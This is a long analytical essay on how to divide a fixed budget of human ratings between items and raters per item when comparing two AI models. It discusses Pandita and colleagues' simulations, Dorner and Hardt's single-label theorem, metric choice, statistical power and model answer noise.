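An "at least ten" rule describes the smallest number of raters (K) that works, but the preprint's table doesn't give that minimum. It gives the K with the lowest p-value, and other values of K at the same budget may also have passed.

On JobsQ1, the table lists K = 40 for total variation, but K = 1 with 250 ratings must also pass. Accuracy passes with that design, at p = 0.035. With one rating per item, accuracy, total variation and Wins must all produce the same p-value, because A's leads on them differ only by a fixed factor.

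With a larger budget, a reliable result doesn't require large panels. On Toxicity, 2,500 comments with one rating each are enough for accuracy, so they are also enough for total variation. On DICES, 1,000 conversations with one rating each are enough for both. Large panels roughly halve the number of ratings that total variation needs on these datasets, which may be worth a lot to a team that pays for every rating.

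At the smallest budgets for total variation on Toxicity, DICES and D3code, a single rating per item must fail, because accuracy fails there at every K. The smallest K that works for these three datasets is between 2 and the K in the table. It could be below ten or well above it.

Raising K can even make a comparison worse. In a chart based on Toxicity, Pandita and colleagues fix the total at 2,500 ratings and show how often model A, which is better by design, comes out ahead.

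| K | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The chart's numbers fit an ε of 0.1, which would put A ahead about 85% of the time at K = 1. They don't fit the 0.2 given in the caption or the 0.01 given in the labels inside the chart. The low percentages for accuracy at large K are partly due to ties, which are common when a benchmark has only 10 or 25 items.

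For total variation, ten raters are close to the worst choice in this table. One rater for each of 2,500 comments does almost as well as 250 raters for each of ten comments, and every split in between does worse. The pattern extends beyond Toxicity at this budget. At ε = 0.1, Pandita and colleagues report that the p-value for total variation rises sharply until K = 10 and only then falls, at every budget. A team that went from five raters to ten because of the headlines, and halved its items to stay within budget, might have gained nothing.

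### Six conversations and eighty raters

The designs with the lowest p-values for total variation contain very few items. On DICES, 500 ratings at K = 80 cover six conversations. The corresponding designs cover eight comments on Toxicity, seven texts on D3code and six tweets on JobsQ1. On JobsQ3, 250 ratings at K = 240 cover a single tweet. The best JobsQ3 design for KL divergence, 500 ratings at K = 500, also covers one tweet. Six conversations are too few for a benchmark team to decide which model is safer, however many people rate them.

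These designs do well in the simulation because the noise affects model B on every item but does not affect model A. Nearly any item can therefore show which model is worse if enough people rate it.

Suppose 70% of people find a comment toxic. Model A answers "toxic" with a probability of 70%, while the noise at ε = 0.3 lowers model B's probability to, say, 55%. With 80 human ratings and 80 answers from each model, A's answers will be closer to the human ones about 85% of the time. If the distances are averaged over six such comments, A will lead about 99% of the time. The simulator draws new items for each of its 1,000 repetitions, so its p-values do account for chance variation among items, but that variation has little effect when A is better on every item.

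Real models fail on different items, so which model looks better on six comments depends on the comments chosen. Suppose model A is closer to the raters on 60% of all comments and model B on the other 40%, and each comment has enough raters to leave no doubt about which model is closer. On a random set of six comments, A comes out ahead only 54% of the time, ties with B 28% of the time, and falls behind 18% of the time. Adding raters would not change these figures, but with 200 comments A comes out ahead more than 99% of the time.

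The arithmetic behind this is simple for a score that averages over individual ratings. The variance of A's average lead has two parts:

variance of the lead = (variation between items) / N + (variation within items) / (N × K)

Here the variation between items is how much A's true lead differs from one item to another, and the variation within items comes from the raters and the models' randomness. The second part of the formula depends only on the total budget. The first part depends only on N, so at a fixed budget every increase in K makes it larger. Total variation complicates this because A's expected lead also changes with K, but the first part remains.

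*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) gives a general proof that the variance of a model's average score is lowest when every rating goes to a different item, because repeated ratings of one item share that item's difficulty. It also proves that two models should be scored on the same items as far as possible, so that the shared difficulty cancels out. The tendency of one model to do well on an item where the other does badly still remains.

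The size of this tendency will vary between benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 10.5% of the variance in a safety evaluation that used AI models as judges to the interaction between item and model. That share is modest, but a design with six items does very little to average it out. The same paper also examines how to divide an evaluation budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and finds that shifting towards more items and more versions of the prompt roughly halved the error. The repetitions in the MMLU analysis were model calls, not human ratings.

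*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) adds evidence from human ratings. It tested ways to distribute a fixed number of labels across items in emotion and dialogue datasets when the goal is to predict how whole panels would rate those items. Spreading the labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14. Each further label on the same item helped less than the one before. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit based on the logarithm of the predicted probability) and the second by 0.221. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule, and predicting a panel's ratings is a different task from choosing between two models. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with six items and eighty raters as general advice.

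A team that did build such a benchmark would struggle to work out its margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but inadequate for small ones. Resampling the items, the other common method, is also limited, because six items can form only 462 different collections, all made of the same six. A single tweet can form only one, so the method would show no uncertainty about the choice of tweet.

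### What the study's stated limits mean for the result

Of the limits Pandita and colleagues acknowledge, their use of a single kind of noise matters most for the item counts. If model B's errors had been concentrated on a tenth of the items, a six-item benchmark would have included none of those items about half the time (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53). Detecting the difference would then have required far more items, and the best K for total variation would probably have been much lower.

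The study leaves out soft labels, which are probabilities that a model reports directly. This probably makes the large panels look more necessary than they are, because each model's 80 sampled answers add random variation. If model A reported its exact probabilities, the gap between its distribution and the human one would vary as much with 40 raters as it now does with 80.

The researchers did not validate their results on new data, but existing data could provide a partial check for the designs with few items and many raters. The 350 conversations in DICES can be divided into 58 separate benchmarks of six, with 123 ratings per conversation. Someone could run two real chatbot safety classifiers on all 58 benchmarks and count how often the same one wins. Because the benchmarks would share their raters, the check would show only how much the choice of conversations matters, but that is the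 part of the result most in doubt.

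## Why the choice of metric decides between more items and more raters

A team can use its next rating on a new comment or on one that people have already rated. The better choice depends on what the metric does with each item's ratings before it averages over items. If the metric only averages the ratings, a new comment is always better. But accuracy first turns the ratings into a vote, and total variation first turns them into a distance, so the size of model A's lead changes with K, the number of ratings per item.

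### Averages of individual ratings

Suppose a team wants to know what share of all ratings in a collection of comments would be "toxic". The share is 70% overall, but it varies from comment to comment, as in the simulated collection with Dirichlet parameters of 7 and 3. The average of K ratings of one comment misses that comment's true share by a random amount, with a variance equal to the within-item variance divided by K. The comment's true share also differs from the overall 70%, and the variance of that difference is the between-item variance. Averaging over N comments divides both by N, which gives the same two parts as the formula for A's lead in the previous section:

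variance of the average = (between-item variance) / N + (within-item variance) / (N × K)

In this collection, the between-item variance is 0.019 and the within-item variance is 0.191. A budget of 1,000 ratings then gives these results:

| K | Comments | Standard deviation of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |

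One rating per comment is best, and it would be best for any collection in which comments differ at all. For the same total number of ratings, collecting K ratings per comment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (K − 1) × ρ, where ρ (rho) is the between-item share of the total variance. Here ρ is 1/11, so at K = 100 the variance is 10 times as large, and 1,000 ratings give an estimate no more precise than 100 ratings of different comments would. In the simulated Jobs datasets, the tweets are nearly identical and ρ is below 0.001, so collecting 100 ratings per tweet increases the variance by less than 10%.

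The result assumes that adding a comment costs nothing beyond the rating itself. It also applies to comparisons of two models if the score is an average over individual ratings, such as the share of ratings that a model's answers match.

### What a majority vote does to a lead

For the comment in the simulation example, a human rater and model A each answer "toxic" with a probability of 70%, and model B does so with a probability of 60%. With one rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human rater 58% of the time and B 54%, so A leads by 4 percentage points. With very many ratings and answers, the plurality is "toxic" for the humans and both models, so both models score 100% even though B's probability of answering "toxic" differs from the humans'.

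In between, the lead rises and then falls. The table compares this comment with a clearer one that 95% of people find toxic. With the same noise, model B has an 80% chance of answering "toxic" on that comment. Each panel has an odd number of members to avoid tied votes.

| K | A's lead on the 70% comment | A's lead on the 95% comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 13.5 points |
| 5 | 10.4 | 5.7 |
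| 25 | 13.2 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 2.1 | 0 |

On the clear comment, B's flaw is easiest to see in single answers, and more than half of it is hidden with even five answers. A collection with many clear comments therefore loses most of its evidence of the flaw as K grows. Pandita and colleagues explain their accuracy results similarly, saying that both models' accuracy rises with K, so model B can catch up.

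It also explains why model A wins on accuracy less often as K grows in the paper's Toxicity chart, from 86% of runs at K = 1 to 41% at K = 100. At ε = 0.1, the value that fits the chart, model B's answers follow the human probabilities 90% of the time. With unlimited answers, B's most common answer could therefore differ from the human one only on comments that between 44% and 56% of people find toxic. At K = 100, the benchmark has 25 comments, and few or none may fall in that range, so the models often tie.

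In the study, K is both the number of ratings per comment and the number of answers from each model, and the two have opposite effects. A's lead on the 70% comment peaks at a K of around 15, which suggests that a moderate K is best, but that peak combines both effects. The next table separates them for a benchmark of 2,500 ratings made up entirely of such comments. Each figure is A's average lead divided by its standard deviation, so a higher figure means a more reliable lead. If leads follow a bell curve, the study's threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to a figure of about 2.3.

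| Human ratings | One answer per model | Five answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each of 2,500 comments | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 for each of 500 comments | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Going from one human rating to five makes the comparison less reliable in both columns. The whole improvement from 3.0 to 3.8 comes from running the models more often, though under the study's design it would look like the effect of a larger K. A team that cares about accuracy on contested comments would do better to run each model five times and still ask one person per comment. This slightly changes the question from how good a single answer is to how good a model's usual answer is, and a user who sees only one answer may care more about the first.

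### Dorner and Hardt's theorem

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) supports the advice to collect one rating per item, at least when there are two categories. It proves that, with a large enough budget, a benchmark is most likely to identify the more accurate of two models if each item has a single label.

In their setup, the correct label for each item is the one that most raters in the whole pool would choose. Each rater independently gives that label with some probability q above 50%. The team collects an odd number of labels per item, takes the majority vote and picks the model with the higher accuracy. Each model gives one fixed answer per item, unlike the models in the Google and RIT study.

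Errors in the labels shrink the measured gap between the models. If the models' errors are independent of the labels' errors, the better model's expected lead is

(2q − 1) × (true difference in accuracy)

With q = 0.75, a true difference of 10 points looks like 5. A majority vote among three raters is right more often than a single rater, which multiplies the measured difference by 1 + 2q(1 − q), at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The extra items therefore help more than the vote, and Dorner and Hardt show that the same holds for panels of any size.

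That comparison is still not a proof, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which only puts an upper limit on the probability of error. The limit could be looser for one design than for the other. Dorner and Hardt instead use Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly the probability of an unlikely average falls as the sample grows. Let x be the probability that an item's label favours the better model, y the probability that it favours the worse one, and z the probability that the models agree. With N items, the chance that the better model fails to come out ahead is at most

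(2√(xy) + z)^N

and for large N it shrinks at the rate this formula gives. The rest of the proof shows that single labels always have the faster rate. When q is exactly 50%, voting improves nothing, so having more items must win. Dorner and Hardt then prove that the advantage never disappears as q rises.

Suppose the two models are right 80% and 70% of the time and each label is right 75% of the time. With 1,500 labels in total, the formula puts the chance of failure at no more than 0.7% with one label per item and 4.3% with three. Using three labels per item would take about 58% more labels to bring the limit down to 0.7%.

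The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt believe it holds for budgets of any size. They calculated the exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of settings, with three or eleven labels per item and between 1 and 1,001 items, and found no real exception. Their April 2026 revision still presents the general statement as a conjecture. It also leaves open the case of more than two categories. They think a plurality vote might then extract enough extra information to make several labels per item worthwhile in some cases.

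Their other conditions are that new items are cheap and that label errors don't systematically favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt consider violations of the second condition unusual, but one could realistically occur if the stronger model's lead comes from difficult comments, such as sarcastic ones, where the raters are also least reliable.

Suppose the better model alone is right on 15% of comments, and 60% of raters label those correctly. The worse model alone is right on another 5%, and 90% of raters label those correctly. With one label per comment, the better model gains 0.2 × 15 = 3 points on the first group and loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on the second, so it finishes one point behind. Adding more comments makes this wrong ranking more certain. With the majority label from three raters, the better model is still slightly behind. Five raters put it ahead by 0.6 points and 25 raters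 by 5.4, compared with a true lead of 10.

Single labels are still a reasonable default despite such a case. In Dorner and Hardt's calculations, they did better in two thirds of the settings where labels were less reliable on the better model's side. But a team that suspects its models differ mainly on hard items should check a sample of those items with larger panels before trusting a ranking based on single labels.

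### Agreement and conflict with the Google and RIT study

The two studies agree on accuracy with two or three categories, although they use different models and definitions of "better". In the simulations, the best K was one or two on Toxicity, DICES and D3code. With twelve categories, the best K for accuracy was 80 or 100 raters, which might support Dorner and Hardt's suspicion about plurality votes. The result might also come from the 80 or 100 answers per model, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

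Korn and Welty's general advice conflicts with Dorner and Hardt's theorem. Korn and Welty warn that three or five raters per item are often too few, but the theorem implies that they are too many for a benchmark that ranks models by accuracy, because the same number of ratings could cover three or five times as many items with one rater each. Korn and Welty's separate advice for accuracy, to add items, agrees with the theorem.

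The two teams also start from different goals. Pandita and colleagues conclude that raising K is often more effective than raising N, and they want evaluation to move beyond a single true label. Dorner and Hardt accept, "for better or worse," that a benchmark reduces each model to its accuracy, and they ask how to build one cheaply. They make an exception when a model's actual accuracy matters more than its rank, since even a perfect model would score only 75% against labels that are right 75% of the time.

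According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has also studied why they have driven progress despite their flaws.

### Why total variation needs many ratings

Total variation behaves differently because two small samples look far apart even when they come from the same source. If five people and five answers from model A all have a 70% chance of being "toxic", the two groups will rarely split in exactly the same way. Their average distance is 0.446 on the study's scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. These are the expected distances from the human ratings for the 70% comment, with model B at 60% as before:

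| K | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.492 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.208 | 0.105 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At K = 5, the distance that arises by chance hides most of B's flaw. The chance distance and the true distance combine roughly like the short sides of a right triangle, so 0.45 and 0.2 give about 0.49 instead of 0.65. Most of B's flaw becomes visible only when the chance distance falls well below 0.2. Because the chance distance is inversely proportional to the square root of K, halving it takes four times as many ratings per item.

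A's lead in total variation is larger at K = 1 than at K = 5, but with one rating and one answer per item, total variation contains the same information as accuracy. A's lead at K = 1 is therefore twice its 4-point lead in accuracy. No metric can measure the spread of opinion on an item from a single rating.

As K grows from 1, total variation therefore loses the evidence that accuracy uses before it gains evidence about the spread. With 2,500 ratings of comments like this one, A's lead divided by its standard deviation is 3.0 at K = 1, 2.0 at K = 5 and 3.7 at K = 100. Only the value at K = 5 would fail the study's test. Pandita and colleagues saw the same pattern at ε = 0.1, where the p-value rose until K = 10 and then fell. At higher ε, B's flaw is large enough to stand out from the chance distance with fewer ratings, and the p-value generally fell from the start.

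Wins has the same weakness because it uses total variation to determine which model is closer on each item. At ε = 0.1, its p-value also rose until K = 10 but then levelled off.

A small K can rank the wrong model first. A hypothetical model C that always answers "toxic" has an expected total variation of 0.6 on the 70% comment at every K, because on average 30% of the human ratings disagree with it. Model A, the perfect imitator, scores 0.84 at K = 1 and 0.66 at K = 2, both worse than C, and overtakes C at K = 3. On a comment that 90% of people find toxic, A needs 11 raters to overtake C.

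This is a better argument for using more than ten raters than the p-values are. A team that scores models with total variation and uses five raters will tend to favour overconfident models on all but the most contested comments, and adding comments won't correct this bias. The study's simulations can't show the problem because they generate model B's responses by adding noise to the raters' responses, and never test a model that always predicts the majority label.

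### Measuring the spread with single ratings

Total variation requires large panels because of its formula, but other metrics can compare distributions without them. One is the squared distance, which forecasters call the Brier score. For each category, it squares the difference between the model's probability and the human share, and then adds the results. Chance variation in the human ratings raises both models' squared distances by the same amount on average, so it cancels out when you subtract one model's score from the other's.

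Suppose both models report their probabilities directly, 70% for A and 60% for B. Each "toxic" rating of the comment adds 0.14 to A's lead, and each "not toxic" rating subtracts 0.26. With 70% of ratings "toxic", the lead averages 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02. This equals the squared distance between B and the human population (0.1² + 0.1²), and it is the same at K = 1 as at K = 100.

The lead is now a plain average over ratings, so the variance formula applies and one rating per comment is best. With 2,500 comments like this one, the lead is 5.5 times its standard deviation. With total variation, the same reported probabilities and 100 ratings of each of 25 comments, the ratio is slightly higher, at 6.2. But this comparison assumes that all comments are alike. Real comments differ, which would hurt the 25-comment design much more. Model C also now ranks correctly behind A, with an expected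 squared distance from a single rating of 0.60, compared with 0.42 for A.

KL divergence also uses the human ratings only as an average when you subtract one model's score from the other's. Yet on every dataset except JobsQ1, it did best with 100 or more ratings per item. This is probably because the study estimates each model's probabilities from K sampled answers, which often miss a category when K is small. Sampling more answers from each model would solve that without extra human ratings.

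Increasing the number of raters is the only way to learn how people are split on a particular comment. But a team can find out which of two models is closer to the human distribution overall by asking one person about each of many comments, provided it uses a suitable metric and gets good estimates of the models' probabilities. So Korn and Welty go too far when they write that increasing the number of raters "is the only way" to capture total variation in human opinion.

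### Disagreement as information or as error

The dispute over whether to measure the spread of opinion at all is older than the Google and RIT study. Chris Welty, one of the study's four researchers, and Lora Aroyo argued in 2013 that many tasks have no objective truth, so it is essential to take disagreement into account. They later called it a myth that one label is enough. Korn and Welty add that even where a single truth exists, it may be impossible to measure. In their view, the assumption of one right label stops holding as AI moves into subjective areas such as ethics and harmful intent.

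There is evidence that disagreement among raters can be useful. Dorner and Hardt cite research which found that disagreement about medical images is informative, and other work that trains models to predict individual raters' answers in order to preserve minority views. If the 30% of raters who call a comment toxic mostly belong to the group it insults, a majority vote discards the judgments of the people the benchmark is supposed to protect.

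In Dorner and Hardt's theorem, by contrast, every minority rating is an error. This makes sense for a question such as whether a tweet says that someone has left a job. A rater who misses the word "not" has made a mistake, and a model shouldn't get a better score for making the same mistake as often as raters do. Dorner and Hardt limit their result to cases where everyone accepts the majority's answer as the target, and they agree with Aroyo and Welty that one label is too few for a detailed understanding of what raters think.

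Choosing the wrong view can reverse a ranking. Suppose "toxic" is the correct answer for the 70% comment and the other 30% of raters are mistaken. Model C is then always right and model A is wrong 30% of the time, but total variation with a large panel ranks A first, with a score near zero against C's 0.6. If the 30% instead have good reason to disagree, C is the worse model because its answers never reflect their view. Accuracy would still rank C first at K = 1, with 70% against A's 58%, and would show a tie with a very large panel.

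The model's purpose often determines which metric to use. A system that predicts how an audience will react to a joke should reproduce the spread of reactions. A moderation filter has to keep or remove each comment, but removing a comment that 51% of people find toxic is different from removing one that 95% do. Scoring the filter by the share of individual ratings that match its decisions would take that difference into account. The wrong decision would score only 2 points lower than the right one on the first comment, but 90 points lower on the second. This score, too, is a plain average, so it works best with one rating per comment.

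A 70/30 split among raters looks the same whether it comes from careless reading or from real differences of opinion, and with only one rating per item, the split isn't visible at all. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend starting a new benchmark by collecting several ratings for a small sample of items and using them to improve the instructions and the choice of raters. If clearer instructions remove most of the disagreement, it was mostly error. If people who understand the question still disagree, a majority label will hide differences of opinion that the benchmark may need to measure.

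## How the required number of ratings grows as two models get closer

Korn and Welty say that around 1,000 ratings can be enough, but they don't say how different the two models have to be. In the simulations, that figure applies when ε = 0.3, meaning that model B takes 30% of its answers from random noise. That is a fairly large difference. If each item has a single rating, the noise matches it no more often than blind guessing would, so B is 30% of the way from perfectly imitating the raters to guessing.

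On the simulated Toxicity data, model A matches a single human rating about 63.5% of the time. No model that imitates the raters can do better, because two raters agree with each other only that often. Model B scores 59.5%, and guessing scores 50%. A's 4-point lead over B is therefore about 30% of the gap between A and guessing. Two successive versions of a good model could easily be much less than 4 points apart.

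### Why halving the difference takes four times the ratings

Whether a lead stands out from chance depends on its ratio to its own standard deviation. With one rating per item, this is

ratio = lead × √N / (standard deviation of the lead on one item)

If the lead is half as large, √N has to double to keep the ratio the same, so the number of ratings, N, has to quadruple. If the lead is a tenth as large, N has to be a hundred times as large.

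On Toxicity at ε = 0.3, A's average lead is 0.041 and the standard deviation on one comment is 0.635. With 2,500 comments, the ratio is 3.2, which implies an average p-value of 0.012, the value that Pandita and colleagues report. The same calculation for smaller differences shows how many comments would just meet the study's threshold, an average p-value of 0.05:

| ε | A's lead in accuracy | Comments needed, one rating each |
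|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 points | 1,300 |
| 0.15 | 2.0 | 5,100 |
| 0.075 | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| 0.0375 | 0.5 | 78,000 |

Halving the gap between two models multiplies the required number of ratings by slightly less than four, because closer models also give the same answer a little more often, which reduces the chance variation. The largest budget in the simulations was 50,000 ratings, which would have been too few to reliably detect a half-point lead in accuracy with one rating per item.

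### Statistical power

A design's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes the reverse calculation, which starts from a fixed number of items and finds the smallest difference the design can reliably distinguish from noise, called the minimum detectable effect.

The usual formula for the number of items, as in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), is

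N = (z for the significance level + z for the power)² × variance / lead²

The z values come from the bell curve. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. The 4-point lead on Toxicity then requires 2.8² × 0.404 / 0.0406², or about 1,900 comments. Other designs would detect the same lead this often:

| Comments, one rating each | Power of a two-sided test |
|---|---|
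| 940 | 50% |
| 1,330 | 64% |
| 1,930 | 80% |
| 2,580 | 90% |

The 1,330 comments that just meet the study's threshold would miss a real 4-point lead about one time in three.

With 940 comments, the power is only 50% because the true lead, 4.1 points, is exactly the smallest lead that counts as significant. *Exact replication*, an article about preclinical medical research, compares repeating such a borderline result at the same sample size to tossing a coin.

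The coin-toss estimate holds only if the first experiment measured the difference correctly, and a result that only just reached significance has often overstated it. If the true lead were 2 points, a benchmark of 940 comments would detect it only about 17% of the time, and the measured lead would then be at least twice the real one. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) used more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate how often significant results repeat. A trial with p = 0.05 had less than a 30% chance of being significant again, and a trial with p = 0.005 had a 50% chance. At p = 0.05, the direction of the effect still had a 93% probability of being right. AI benchmarks may have a different mix of large and small differences, but a team that publishes only its significant comparisons will overstate the differences in the same way.

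Some widely used safety tests have low power, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The paper considers a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and a new version that halves the rate. Across eight test suites, the power to detect this improvement ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test. The number is this large because the formula uses the absolute difference between the rates, which is only half a percentage point. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

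### The companion study of numerical ratings

*Forest vs Tree* gives its minimum budgets for only one size of difference between two models. The same team's companion study, which uses ratings on a numerical scale, gives them for three sizes. It appeared in March 2026 in the findings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, an earlier workshop paper by members of the team, reported that comparing closer models takes more raters than benchmark makers typically hire.

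Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to seven datasets. Besides Toxicity, they used:

- MultiDomain Agreement, 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19, with 5 ratings each for offensiveness
- Amazon, 20,415 products with 5 review scores each
- HS-Brexit, 1,120 tweets about Brexit, with 6 ratings each for hate speech
- ConvAbuse, 4,185 conversations with chatbots, which at least 3 experts each checked for abuse
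- ArMIS, 964 Arabic tweets with 3 ratings each for misogyny
- Measuring Hate Speech, 39,565 comments rated by 7,912 people

For each dataset, the researchers looked at how the average and spread of ratings varied from item to item, and picked families of probability distributions with similar shapes. They did this by eye, which they acknowledge as a limitation. As in the original simulator, each item's ratings come from a bell curve. Any rating beyond the end of the scale is moved to the end point, which imitates the many real comments that nearly everyone rates "not toxic".

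Here ε is the limit on the random shift in model B's average. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 allows a shift of up to 0.2 in either direction. The average size of the shift is then 0.1, which is less than half a step on a five-level scale. The same ε therefore represents a different gap between the models than it does in *Forest vs Tree*.

In this study, mean absolute error and Wins compare a model's average response to each item with the average human rating. The third main metric, earth mover's distance, measures how far, on average, the human ratings would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of the model's responses. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and a model answers 3 every time. Both averages are 3, so the absolute error is zero. But four of the five human ratings would have to move two steps, so the earth mover's distance is 1.6.

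These are the smallest budgets that gave p < 0.05 for mean absolute error:

| Dataset | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Amazon | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| HS-Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | none |
| ConvAbuse | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| ArMIS | 4,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

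Halving ε typically multiplied the required budget by about five, and never by less than four. Some of the variation arises because only certain budgets were tested, so a design that narrowly failed at one had to move up to the next.

The Wins metric never needed fewer ratings than mean absolute error and usually needed two to four times as many. Earth mover's distance needed fewer than mean absolute error only once, on HS-Brexit at ε = 0.1. Across all three metrics, the required number of ratings at ε = 0.2 ranged from 200 on Measuring Hate Speech to 20,000 for Wins on HS-Brexit.

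Much of the hundredfold range comes from how much raters disagree. In the fitted distributions, ratings of the same item have a typical standard deviation of roughly 0.06 on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.23 on HS-Brexit. On Measuring Hate Speech, where raters disagree little, one rating per item was best for mean absolute error and Wins at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, all the other datasets did best with 100 ratings per item on all three metrics. These results don't include more than 100 ratings per item, so the best number may be higher.

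For mean absolute error, comparing closer models takes larger panels as well as more ratings. As with total variation, a shift much smaller than the distance that arises by chance adds little to that distance. Halving such a small shift reduces A's lead to about a quarter. If K stays the same, a team could need up to sixteen times as many items. If the team quadruples K, the chance distance halves along with the shift, so the same number of items is enough and the total number of ratings grows fourfold.

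Because of these budgets, Homan and colleagues consider even 5 to 10 responses per item too few for many common metrics. ArMIS contains 2,892 ratings and HS-Brexit 6,720, so both fall short of the table's budgets at ε = 0.2, no matter how the ratings are divided.

### Resampling items, or items and ratings

A team that estimates a p-value by resampling a single dataset can redraw only the items and leave each item's ratings unchanged. Homan and colleagues use a multistage bootstrap, which redraws the items and then the ratings within each one. A comment with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 averages 2.6, but a redraw might give 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, which averages 3.4.

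The Google and Rochester Institute of Technology study compared the power of the multistage bootstrap on Toxicity at ε = 0.1 with that of three standard tests: a permutation test, Welch's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. These tests average each item's ratings before comparing the models. The multistage bootstrap reached 90% power with fewer items than any of them. The choice of sampling method otherwise made little difference in the study, unlike the choice of metric, which mattered a lot.

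The result is hard to reconcile with earlier work by Wein and colleagues, in which resampling both items and ratings overestimated the p-value for mean absolute error more than resampling items alone did. A likely explanation is that the simulator draws fresh data from a known source, which a real team can't do.

Resampling only the items also accounts for rater disagreement better than the team's criticism of ordinary tests suggests. Each item's score comes from its own few ratings, so the scores already vary between items partly because the raters vary. For a plain average, this captures all of the raters' chance variation as long as the ratings of different items are independent. Redrawing the ratings as well counts that variation twice, which makes the test too cautious. The multistage bootstrap is therefore not a safe default for a team with a single dataset, even though it did well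 in the power analysis.

### From 25,000 ratings to 1,000

The companion study's conclusion is much less encouraging than the blog post's. Homan and colleagues write that current practice is not good enough to compare two systems confidently, because test sets with 25,000 to 50,000 ratings are rare. Even with 1,000 items, they say, comparing systems by mean absolute error takes at least 25 raters per item.

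These numbers describe closer models and a design that uses more ratings than necessary. On Toxicity at ε = 0.05, the design in the table with the fewest total ratings has 100 items with 100 ratings each, or 10,000 ratings. For a shift this small, the strength of the comparison grows roughly in proportion to the number of ratings per item (K), but only with the square root of the number of items (N). A team that uses 1,000 items instead can therefore reduce K by a factor of only about three, to around 32. That brings the total to about 32,000 ratings, which is in the range the researchers mention.

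When the difference is large, the two studies give similar answers. At ε = 0.2, mean absolute error needs 1,000 ratings or fewer on three of the seven datasets. The later figure of 1,000 also assumes a large difference, the best division of the ratings and the metric that needs the fewest ratings. Under the quadrupling rule, a difference one sixth as large would require 36,000 ratings instead of 1,000. The higher figure is more realistic for teams comparing closely matched models on a benchmark with a reasonable number of items.

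### Noise in the models' own answers

A team can also detect smaller differences by collecting more answers from each model. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much models' answers vary on tests with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

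Wang compared all pairs of models on each test, question by question, which cancels much of the data noise. The prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise that remained.

HumanEval is a programming test with 164 questions. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, two models that get about half of them right must differ by 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the answers by question lowers this threshold to 8 points. If each model's scores are also averaged over many answers to every question, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. Without the averaging, lowering it from 8 points to 4 would take about four times as many questions.

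Averaging has a limited benefit because it doesn't reduce data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise is about twice as large as data noise when measured in standard errors. Averaging four answers per question would reduce the smallest detectable difference to 63% of its original size, sixteen would reduce it to 50%, and unlimited answers would reduce it to only 45%. Averaging can help more when two models are nearly alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. Data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a quarter of its original size.

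A team can't get the same benefit by making its models less random. On CRUXEval, another programming test, lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) from 0.8 to 0.2 made data noise the larger part instead of prediction noise, but the total hardly changed. Wang found that the total is predictable enough for a rule of thumb, in which the standard error of the difference between two models is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is their accuracy and N is the number of questions. For two models that each get about 80% of 500 questions right, this is 1.8 points, so a lead based on one answer per question has to be about 3.5 points to be significant.

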